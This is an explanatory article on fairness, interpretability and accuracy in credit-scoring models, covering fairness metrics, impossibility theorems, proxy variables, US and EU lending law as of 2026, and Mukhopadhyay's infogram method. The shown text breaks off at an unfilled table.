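# Admissible machine learning: balancing fairness, interpretability and accuracy in high-stakes decisions

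## What a credit model is asked to do

Admissible machine learning is an approach to building predictive models for decisions with serious consequences for people, such as lending, hiring and bail. It aims for models that predict well, treat groups fairly and let people see how they work, so that an organisation may lawfully use them. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, 2021) introduced the name for a problem practitioners already had, which is that they may be unable to deploy the model with the best predictions. Mukhopadhyay and later writers in this literature use "efficient" to mean that a model predicts accurately, not that it needs little computing power.

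Much of the work concerns lending, where lenders have legal duties concerning fairness, interpretability and accuracy. For example, a bank might predict which applicants will default (fail to repay) and approve those whose predicted risk is below a cutoff.

### Scores, cutoffs and accuracy

The bank starts with training data, which are records of past borrowers that include the facts known at the time and the outcome known later. A public dataset often used in this field comes from a Taiwanese bank in October 2005. It covers 30,000 cardholders and includes 23 inputs, such as credit limit, age, gender, education and recent payment history, and a label for whether each customer defaulted. A training algorithm searches for a rule that connects the inputs to the outcome, and the analyst tests the rule on records kept out of the training. The rule then gives each new applicant a score, here an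 estimated probability of default. This estimate is more useful to a risk manager than a yes-or-no prediction, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), the data's public download page.

A lender turns a model's score into a decision by applying a cutoff. Suppose 200 people apply, 100 each from groups A and B, and the model scores each applicant's risk of default as either 10% or 40%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. That cutoff suits a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because at a 20% risk the expected gain equals the expected loss.

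| Group | Predicted risk | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80 | 72 | 8 | Approve |
| A | 40% | 20 | 12 | 8 | Refuse |
| B | 10% | 50 | 45 | 5 | Approve |
| B | 40% | 50 | 30 | 20 | Refuse |

Accuracy is the share of people the model classifies correctly. The bank approves 117 people who would repay and refuses 28 who would default, so it is right about 145 of 200, or 72.5%. But 159 of the 200 would repay, so predicting repayment for everybody, without looking at any applications, would be right 79.5% of the time. The score from always predicting the more common outcome is called the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it.

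The example also shows why a model that falls below the baseline can still be useful. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a bank may lose more from a default than from turning away someone who would have repaid. Suppose each repaid loan earns 1 and each default costs 4. Approving everybody earns 159 and loses 164, a net loss of 5. With the model, the bank approves 130 people, earns 117 and loses 52, a net gain of 65.

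In the Taiwan data, 6,636 of the 30,000 customers defaulted, according to OpenML, a public library of datasets. Predicting that no customer would default would therefore be correct 77.88% of the time. Mukhopadhyay cites an earlier comparison of six methods on these data, by Yeh and Lien, in which the chosen neural network reached 83% accuracy, only about five percentage points higher.

AUC avoids the problem because it does not depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half. The 41 defaulters and 159 repayers in the table make 6,519 possible pairs. The model ranks 3,276 of them correctly and ties on 2,697, which gives an AUC of 0.71. Predicting the same risk for everybody ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. AUC does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate.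 If the bank halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the bank would be badly wrong about its losses.

### Measuring fairness between groups

The simplest fairness measure compares approval rates. If a bank approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, the gap is 30 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio is group B's rate divided by group A's, here 50/80, or 0.625. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, and US lenders use the ratio to judge whether a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more.

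A low ratio may reflect a real difference in creditworthiness, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, so it does not by itself show that the bank did anything wrong. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to requiring equal approval rates. A bank could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The requirement would also rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, a bank that knew who would repay would approve 84 people in group A and 75 in group B, a gap of nine points and a ratio of 0.89.

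Hardt and his co-authors prefer to compare people who would behave the same way. Among those who would repay, the bank refuses 12 of 84 in group A (about 14%) and 30 of 75 in group B (40%), so a creditworthy applicant from group B is nearly three times as likely to be turned away as one from group A. Among those who would default, the bank lends to 8 of 16 in group A (50%) and 5 of 25 in group B (20%), so both kinds of error favour group A. Hardt and colleagues call it "equalized odds" when both error rates match across groups. Their weaker condition, "equal opportunity", requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group.

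The table shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. No real bank knows this, because it observes repayment only on the loans it makes. Any error rate for a working lender therefore depends on an estimate of how the people it refused would have behaved.

Calibration requires each score to match the default rate among the people who receive it, in every group. The scores in the table meet this requirement. Of the people with a score of 10%, 8 of 80 default in group A and 5 of 50 in group B. Of those with a score of 40%, 8 of 20 default in group A and 20 of 50 in group B. The bank can therefore treat equal scores equally without asking who belongs to which group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) observes that if calibration failed, the bank would have an incentive to interpret the same score differently for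 different groups.

The bank therefore passes one test perfectly and fails the others by a wide margin on the same applicants. Some of these results also depend on the cutoff. If the bank raises it from 20% to 50%, it approves everybody, so the approval gap vanishes, the adverse impact ratio becomes 1, and the error rates match exactly, although no score has changed. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) makes this a central objection to error-rate measures in credit, because a lender may set the cutoff for reasons such as its appetite for risk or market conditions.

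### Why the measures conflict

Two results from 2016 and 2017 show that, in general, replacing the invented model with a better one would not solve the problem. Both grew from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica and the score's developer, Northpointe, used different measures of fairness, and each was right about its own. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to carry a high-risk label as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

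Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a score can be calibrated within each group, and also give repayers the same average score in both groups and defaulters the same average score in both groups, only in two cases. Either the groups have the same default rate, or the score predicts perfectly. The core of their proof fits the table. Call the average score of repayers *x* and that of defaulters *y*, and suppose both are the same in each group. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to its number of defaulters. Group A has 84 repayers and 16 defaulters, and group B has 75 and 25, so

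84*x* + 16*y* = 16  and  75*x* + 25*y* = 25.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means every repayer scores zero and every defaulter scores one. If the groups had the same default rate, the two equations would be the same line and many solutions would exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can roughly meet all the conditions only if it comes close to perfect prediction or the default rates are close to equal.

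Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a matching result for decisions at a cutoff. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *q* the share of refused applicants who would default, and *m* the share of defaulters whom the bank mistakenly approves. The share of repayers whom the bank refuses is then fixed:

refused repayers = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × (1 − *m*).

In the table, *q* is 40% for both groups. Group A's default rate is 16%, so its error rate is 0.19 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 14%. Group B's default rate is 25%, so its error rate is 0.33 × 1.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Both match the rates counted above. If the bank could approve half the defaulters in both groups and keep *q* at 40%, group B's error rate would fall to 25%, still above group A's 14%. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a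 label that was equally reliable for both groups had to have at least one error rate that differed between them.

Calibrated scores do not guarantee that approvals are equally reliable across groups. If one group has a larger share of its approved members close to the cutoff, its approved members will default more often. Using US FICO credit scores, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports that the most accurate rule based on calibrated scores was correct for 91% of the white people and 79% of the Black people it classed as good risks. Making both approvals and refusals equally reliable across groups lowered accuracy modestly in that dataset, from 88.2% to 86.8%.

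The conflict is wider than the early theorems suggested. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) collects proofs that when two groups have different default rates, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, equal error rates at every cutoff, and the same default risk at any given score. The paper also shows that if the groups' data differ at all, passing a finite list of tests never certifies a model as fair, because the groups always differ in some respect the tests don't cover.

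A lender must therefore choose a fairness measure, and the choice affects its profit. Hardt, Price and Srebro estimated the effect using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, assuming that a lender accepts a default risk of up to 18%. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the greatest possible profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal approval rates 69.8%. Every option except the single cutoff needs a different rule for each race. The researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan, so the ranking of the profit figures is more reliable than their size.

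### Why deleting the protected columns fails

Deleting race, sex and other protected attributes from the data before training does not ensure that a credit model is fair, because other data can encode the deleted attributes, whether or not anyone intends it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) described this problem with the approach, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose training data omit skin colour but include postcode. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a model that uses postcode to predict default can end up sorting people by skin colour, with postcode acting as a proxy.

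How much leaks through is something one can measure. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, took the Taiwan data, removed gender, and trained a second model to guess it from what was left. The guesses reached an AUC of up to 0.65. Age was the strongest clue and marital status the next, and purely financial inputs such as the credit limit carried some signal too. An AUC of 0.65 is clearly better than chance and a long way from identifying anyone. In the same experiments the models that predicted default approved men and women at nearly equal rates, so the leak shows that a model could discriminate by gender, and falls short of showing that these models did. (Their accuracy, 76% to 78%, is also about what one gets by never predicting default.)

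*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the online lender Upstart, describes two difficulties in finding proxies for group membership. First, an average measure such as correlation can miss an input that is uninformative for most people but reveals a few people's group with certainty, such as a box that only members of one group ever tick. Sharma's test therefore looks for the value or range of an input where the group's share is highest. Second, it is hard to choose the threshold for flagging an input. A rule that flags an input when 95% of the people in some range belong to the group requires evidence of 19 to 1 if the group makes up half the population, but about 614 to 1 if it makes up 3%, so it would miss proxies for small minorities. Sharma instead requires the same strength of evidence whatever the group's size. At 19 to 1, an input is flagged for the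 3% group when the group's share reaches about 37%.

This test examines one input at a time, but machine learning is good at combining inputs, and several that look harmless alone can together reveal a person's group. Not every proxy has to be removed. For example, practitioners accept credit scores as legitimate inputs even though the scores differ between demographic groups.

Leaving gender and race out of a credit model can also make it less accurate for the groups this is meant to protect. If women repay more reliably than men with the same financial record, a model without gender will assign both the same blended risk, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. Coots and colleagues found this pattern in 79,251 loans from a US online platform, with gender and race inferred from names. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, a sign that women were paying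 too much for their actual risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, less than those to the other groups, because the model understated their risk and so gave them lower rates.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The remaining demand is that the model be interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow its whole rule. The classic example in lending is a scorecard, which adds points for each missed payment and for a short credit history. The lender refuses anyone whose total is above a set limit. A decision tree with four questions also qualifies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, adds that no single definition of interpretability suits every field, and that models range from fully transparent to only lightly restricted, for example by a rule that predicted risk may never fall as missed payments rise.

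A post hoc method explains what a model does after training, when the model itself is too complex for a person to read, such as several hundred decision trees added together. The method might produce a simpler model that imitates the complex one, or a list of how much each input contributed to one applicant's score.

Rudin objects that such an account cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the complex model everywhere, the bank could use the explanation instead. If it matches for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the bank may not know which ones. An explanation can also match a model's predictions and still misstate its reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, but it would give a defendant a false explanation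 of them.

Restricted model forms and post hoc explanations can be used together. In *A responsible machine learning workflow with focus on interpretable models*, Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) trained models of restricted form on mortgage data, applied post hoc explanations to them, and then checked adverse impact ratios.

Builders who want a model to be accurate, fair and interpretable have four main approaches. They can screen the inputs before training, as Mukhopadhyay proposes, using the infogram, a chart of how predictive and how safe each input is. They can train many models and keep the least discriminatory of those that predict about equally well. They can add limits on unfairness and complexity to the training problem, so that the algorithm searches only among models within those limits. Or they can train a complex model for accuracy and explain its decisions afterwards.

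## Why the law asks for accuracy, reasons and equal treatment together

In the United States, no single law requires a credit model to be accurate, interpretable and fair. Bank supervisors want sound predictions, because a bad model can lose a bank money. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law of 1974, entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision. ECOA also forbids discrimination in lending, as does the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home. Meeting one demand can conflict with another. Adding gender to a model, for instance, might make its pricing of women's loans more accurate, but it would violate ECOA.

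### Sound models

US bank supervisors publish guidance on what they expect of banks' models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had adopted it in 2017. The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so its main concern is whether the bank can rely on a model's results.

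The agencies describe three kinds of check. A review of "conceptual soundness" examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, for example by checking whether about 10% of borrowers given a 10% chance of default did default. Monitoring repeats such comparisons as customers and the economy change. The agencies also want objective experts to criticise the model and to have enough influence in the bank to get it changed. A bank that buys a model should validate it too, even if the vendor withholds the code.

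The agencies treat interpretability only as a way to check that a model is sound. They suggest that when a bank cannot easily assess the theory behind a model, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. They consider complexity a source of risk that calls for more checking when large decisions depend on the model, but they do not require a bank to choose a model that people can interpret.

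The guidance sets no enforceable standards. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other machine learning, including typical credit models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

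### Specific reasons for a refusal

The detailed rules under ECOA are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has administered since 2011. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either give the main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low or that its internal policy ruled out the loan. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

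For a scorecard, the commentary describes a simple method in which the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 15 points for payment history, 20 for length of credit history and 25 for income, and those who just passed averaged 40, 30 and 27. The shortfalls are 25, 10 and 2, so the lender names payment history first and length of credit history second. This works because the score is a sum. In a model with several hundred decision trees, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the lender needs a post hoc method to work out which inputs to name.

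The duty is therefore weaker than Rudin's demand for a model whose whole rule a person can follow. The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the reasons the lender gives must be the true ones, and an approximate explanation of a complex model may identify the wrong factors.

In a 2022 circular on complex models, the CFPB advised that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague explanation by saying its algorithm is too opaque to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender may not choose the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that was not the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of particular spending behaviour, "purchasing history" is probably too general.

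Circulars give an agency's reading of the law and are easier to withdraw than regulations. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty does not depend on the standing of these two circulars, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the 2026 changes to the regulation left the section on refusal notices untouched.

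### The disparate impact test

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. Basing a decision on one of these grounds is disparate treatment, though the law allows narrow exceptions, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system. Disparate treatment also includes deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for one of them, such as refusing certain postcodes to keep out Black applicants.

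Disparate impact does not require intent to discriminate. The doctrine comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no proven connection with job performance. Regulation B applied the same idea to credit from 1977 under the name "effects test". Courts apply the doctrine in three steps, illustrated here with the bank from the previous section, which approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

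Applicants from group B first identify the practice that harms them, here the score with its 20% cutoff, and show that it causes the gap. The adverse impact ratio of 0.625 would be part of their evidence, but a gap alone is not enough. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case under the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court required claimants to point to the policy that produces the disparity.

The bank must then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. It has a good answer, because people scored at 40% defaulted four times as often as people scored at 10%, and using the model turned a loss of 5 into a gain of 65.

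The applicants can still win if they show that the bank could have met the same need with a smaller disparity. Suppose another model approves 77 people from group A and 63 from group B, and of these 140 people, 125 repay and 15 default. The bank earns 125 and loses 60, so it again gains 65, but the ratio rises to 0.82. The second model is a less discriminatory alternative, and the bank has no business reason to prefer the first.

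An alternative that earns 63 is a harder case. Under the old commentary to Regulation B, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means, but the commentary did not specify how much a lender must give up. The test does not require equal approval rates, so the bank may keep a model with a large gap if no comparable alternative exists. The third step is the main legal reason for lenders to search among many models for a fairer one.

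### The CFPB's 2026 rule

The CFPB removed this test from Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes the reference to the effects test and adds that the Act does not provide for it. The new commentary prohibits neutral criteria only where they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of" favouring or disfavouring people by protected characteristic. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes that companies run for disadvantaged groups.

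Intent is an awkward standard for machine learning, because a model can develop a proxy for race without anyone wanting one. The old text let refused applicants challenge the result, while the new text requires them to show that the lender intended it. The law is less clear about a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps the model anyway. Commenters asked the CFPB whether statistical imbalances alone could prove disparate treatment, and it left the question to the courts.

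The Bureau's main argument is about the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a result. ECOA makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis, and the Bureau finds no comparable phrase in it. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the 1977 regulation, had relied only on congressional committee reports.

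The CFPB also argues that fear of disparate impact claims pushes lenders to consider race and sex when they design policies. It says ECOA was meant to stop this practice, which may also raise constitutional problems. It adds that such claims burden developers of AI models that could widen access to credit. An executive order of April 2025 had already made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible.

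Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents point out that Congress wrote ECOA soon after *Griggs* and used the phrase "on the basis of", which also appears in that judgment. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the Act. Opponents also cite ECOA's provision on punitive damages, under which a court considers how far a violation was intentional, which seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may distinguish only between degrees of intent, such as malice and recklessness.

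The most difficult point for the Bureau is another section of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers home lending. Like ECOA, it bans discrimination without mentioning consequences, yet the Supreme Court accepted that it allows disparate impact claims. The Bureau replies that section 805 exempts property appraisers in a way that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, whereas ECOA's exemptions excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained its reading of section 805 so briefly that either side can cite it.

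Courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis of the statute's text, and two more have assumed so without deciding. One of the decisions that found so was later set aside on other grounds. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Opponents object on practical grounds that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. The Bureau replies that any resulting gap in protection is Congress's choice. That is consistent if the Bureau's reading of the Act is right, but the Bureau does not dispute that some harmful models will escape challenge.

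On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, took the same position, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* commits the agency to bringing no disparate impact claims in any context, though it will continue to pursue disparate treatment. The FTC argues that nearly every policy affects groups differently, so disparate impact theory gives enforcers too much discretion. It also criticises the measurements used, including the four-fifths rule, which is the source of the 0.8 warning line, and estimates of race based on surnames and addresses.

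### Lawsuits and remaining duties

Two groups of plaintiffs are challenging the CFPB rule. On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two fair lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C. They allege that the rule is arbitrary, violates ECOA and is procedurally defective, and that the Bureau's acting director did not validly hold office, as Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact liability* (2026) reports. The consultancies also have a commercial interest, since lenders pay them to test for disparate impact.

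The rule remains in force because the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend it while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), Judge Beryl Howell scheduled written arguments from 29 September 2026 to 12 January 2027, so they are incomplete as of early December. According to the same publication, the loser will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

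The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026 in the federal court in Massachusetts. They argue that the rule abandons protections that are still needed, in part because AI can disguise discrimination (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC, which published that account, represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. If the two courts disagree, a Supreme Court ruling would become more likely.

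The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but NCLC notes that the right to sue comes from the Act as the Supreme Court interprets it.

State law matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland added a discriminatory effects standard to its fair housing law in May 2026. One commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would barely change their compliance programmes, because states and private claimants could still sue.

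Private applicants can also still bring disparate impact claims under ECOA, but they must persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the Act. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, so judges decide the meaning for themselves. This helps claimants now, but it would also prevent a future CFPB from restoring the disparate impact test if the courts found no basis for it in the Act.

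ECOA also gives a defence to anyone who follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A claimant may therefore be right about the statute and still recover nothing for a lender's decision made while the 2026 rule was in force.

### Credit scoring in the European Union

The European Union puts more of these demands into one law. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except where its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, document the system, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Lenders must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025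 moves the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides some of this protection. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects to certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

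In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided who owes that information when one company calculates a score and another uses it. A woman who was refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, how it scored her. SCHUFA gave a general outline and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

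A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

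US refusal notices list the factors that mattered, while the Court suggested telling applicants what would have had to be different. Neither requires an interpretable model, but both are easier to satisfy with one. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to have a person review an automated credit assessment.

EU equality law still includes an effects test, called "indirect discrimination". A neutral rule that puts people of a particular sex, race or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage in access to services is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In lending, EU law does not extend this protection to age or religion, though some member states do.

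### What "admissible" means

Whether a model is legally admissible depends on the loan, the place and the date as well as the model's design, although Mukhopadhyay's term suggests that a builder can make a model admissible by design. The main duties in December 2026 are as follows.

| Demand | US mortgage | US credit card | EU consumer loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guidance for banks, not enforceable | Guidance for banks, not enforceable | AI Act duties, from December 2027 under the amending package |
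| Reasons | Specific reasons for a refusal | Specific reasons for a refusal | Explanation of automated decisions |
| No disparate treatment | ECOA and Fair Housing Act | ECOA | Equality law on race and sex |
| No unjustified disparate impact | Fair Housing Act | Some state laws; disputed under ECOA | Equality law on race and sex |

The bank in the earlier example uses a model with a ratio of 0.625, though an equally profitable one would reach 0.82. If the model decides mortgage applications and the groups differ by race, a refused applicant has a strong claim under the Fair Housing Act. If it decides credit card applications in a state without an effects test, neither the CFPB nor the FTC will object, and a private claimant must first establish that ECOA allows claims based on discriminatory effects. In the EU, the bank would struggle to show that its model was necessary.

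A lender that works in several of these markets can maintain separate models or build every model to the strictest rule. It must also plan for the law to change during a model's life, since ECOA gives applicants five years to sue. A lender that stopped looking for fairer alternatives in July 2026 may be able to use ECOA's good-faith defence, but that defence does not cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

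## Choosing the inputs first: how the infogram works

Developers can look for a fair model by training many models and testing each one, or they can first work out which inputs any model should use. Mukhopadhyay calls the first approach "non-constructive" and the second "constructive". He developed the infogram, short for "information diagram", to make the constructive approach practical. It is a chart that plots each input by how well it predicts the outcome and how much information it adds beyond other variables.

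### The case against trying until something passes

Mukhopadhyay's motivating example is an unnamed practitioner in the AI industry who ran 40,000 random forests, with different inputs and settings, to find a fair one. (A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.)

He objects that such a search does not show how to repair a model that fails. If one of the forests has an adverse impact ratio of 0.71, the lender learns that the model is a problem, but not whether the cause is postcode, length of credit history or some combination of inputs, so it can only change the settings and try again. Even when a model passes, the lender does not know why, so if the ratio falls a year later because the applicants have changed, the lender has to start the search over. An analyst who knows that postcode predicts default mainly by revealing race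 can remove it and tell a supervisor why.

Mukhopadhyay also objects that the search has no agreed definition of fairness to aim for. Researchers have proposed more than twenty, and some conflict. A builder who tests every model against a long list of measures may use a lot of computing power to look for a model that does not exist.

The objection about repair is the stronger one. A lender can avoid the conflict between measures by choosing one in advance, such as the adverse impact ratio, and keeping the fairest model that predicts about as well as the best. Screening the inputs does not remove the conflict, because the impossibility theorems apply to every useful but imperfect score, whatever its inputs. Its advantage is that it lets the analyst ask whether each input helps to predict default for any reason other than its connection with race, sex or age.

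The journal version of the paper adds a legal argument. Other methods of reducing bias reweight or relabel the training data, train the model under a fairness constraint, or set a different cutoff for each group. Mukhopadhyay considers all of these legally risky, because they manipulate the data or use protected attributes in training or in decisions. The infogram also uses protected attributes, but only to choose the other inputs, and the finished model does not include the protected attributes. He regards this use as entirely legal.

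### Measuring what an input adds

The method rests on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For an event with probability *p*, such as a default, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has none. A default risk of 40% gives 0.97 bits, 25% gives 0.81, 16% gives 0.63 and 10% gives 0.47.

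Conditional entropy, *H*(*Y* | *S*), is the average uncertainty that remains about an outcome *Y* once one knows *S*. Take the 200 applicants from the earlier bank example, with default as *Y*, group as *S* and the bank's score as the input *X*. The default rate is 16% in group A and 25% in group B. If one knows only the group, the uncertainty is 0.63 bits for the 100 applicants in group A and 0.81 bits for the 100 in group B, an average of 0.723. If one also knows the score, it is 0.47 bits for the 130 applicants with a 10% default rate and 0.97 bits for the 70 with a 40% rate, an average of 0.645. Knowing the score therefore removes 0.078 bits, about 11% of the uncertainty that remained after learning the group.

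That reduction is the conditional mutual information between default and the score, given the group:

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *S*) = *H*(*Y* | *S*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *X*).

The conditional mutual information is zero exactly when *X* does not help to predict *Y* among people with the same *S*. Unlike correlation, it detects every kind of relationship, including curves and interactions. In an extreme example from Mukhopadhyay, *X* and *S* are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and *Y* equals *X* when *S* is 0 and the opposite of *X* when *S* is 1. Neither toss alone helps to predict *Y*, but together they determine it, so the conditional mutual information is one bit.

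### Estimating it with two classifiers

The textbook definition compares how often *Y* and *X* occur together, among people with the same *S*, with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *S*) = average of log₂ [ *f*(*y*, *x* | *s*) / ( *f*(*y* | *s*) × *f*(*x* | *s*) ) ].

Applying this directly is hard. It requires the full distribution of *X* within each protected group, and *X* may include dozens of inputs, some of them numbers and some categories. Mukhopadhyay avoids the problem by splitting the numerator. The joint probability *f*(*y*, *x* | *s*) equals *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) × *f*(*x* | *s*), so the awkward term *f*(*x* | *s*) appears above and below the line and cancels:

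*I*(*Y*; *X* | *S*) = average of log₂ [ *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) / *p*(*y* | *s*) ].

Both remaining terms are probabilities of the outcome given some inputs, which is what a classifier estimates. This gives a procedure that works with any classifier that produces probabilities:

1. Choose a type of classifier. Mukhopadhyay uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.
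2. Train it twice on the same records, once to predict the outcome from the protected attributes alone and once from the protected attributes plus the input.
3. For each record, take the probability that each model assigned to the outcome that actually occurred.
4. Divide the probability from the model with the input by the probability from the model without it, take the logarithm to base 2, and average over all the records.

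The table applies step 4 to the bank, with the true default rates standing in for the two classifiers' estimates.

| Group | Score | Outcome | People | Probability from group and score | Probability from group alone | Log₂ of the ratio | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
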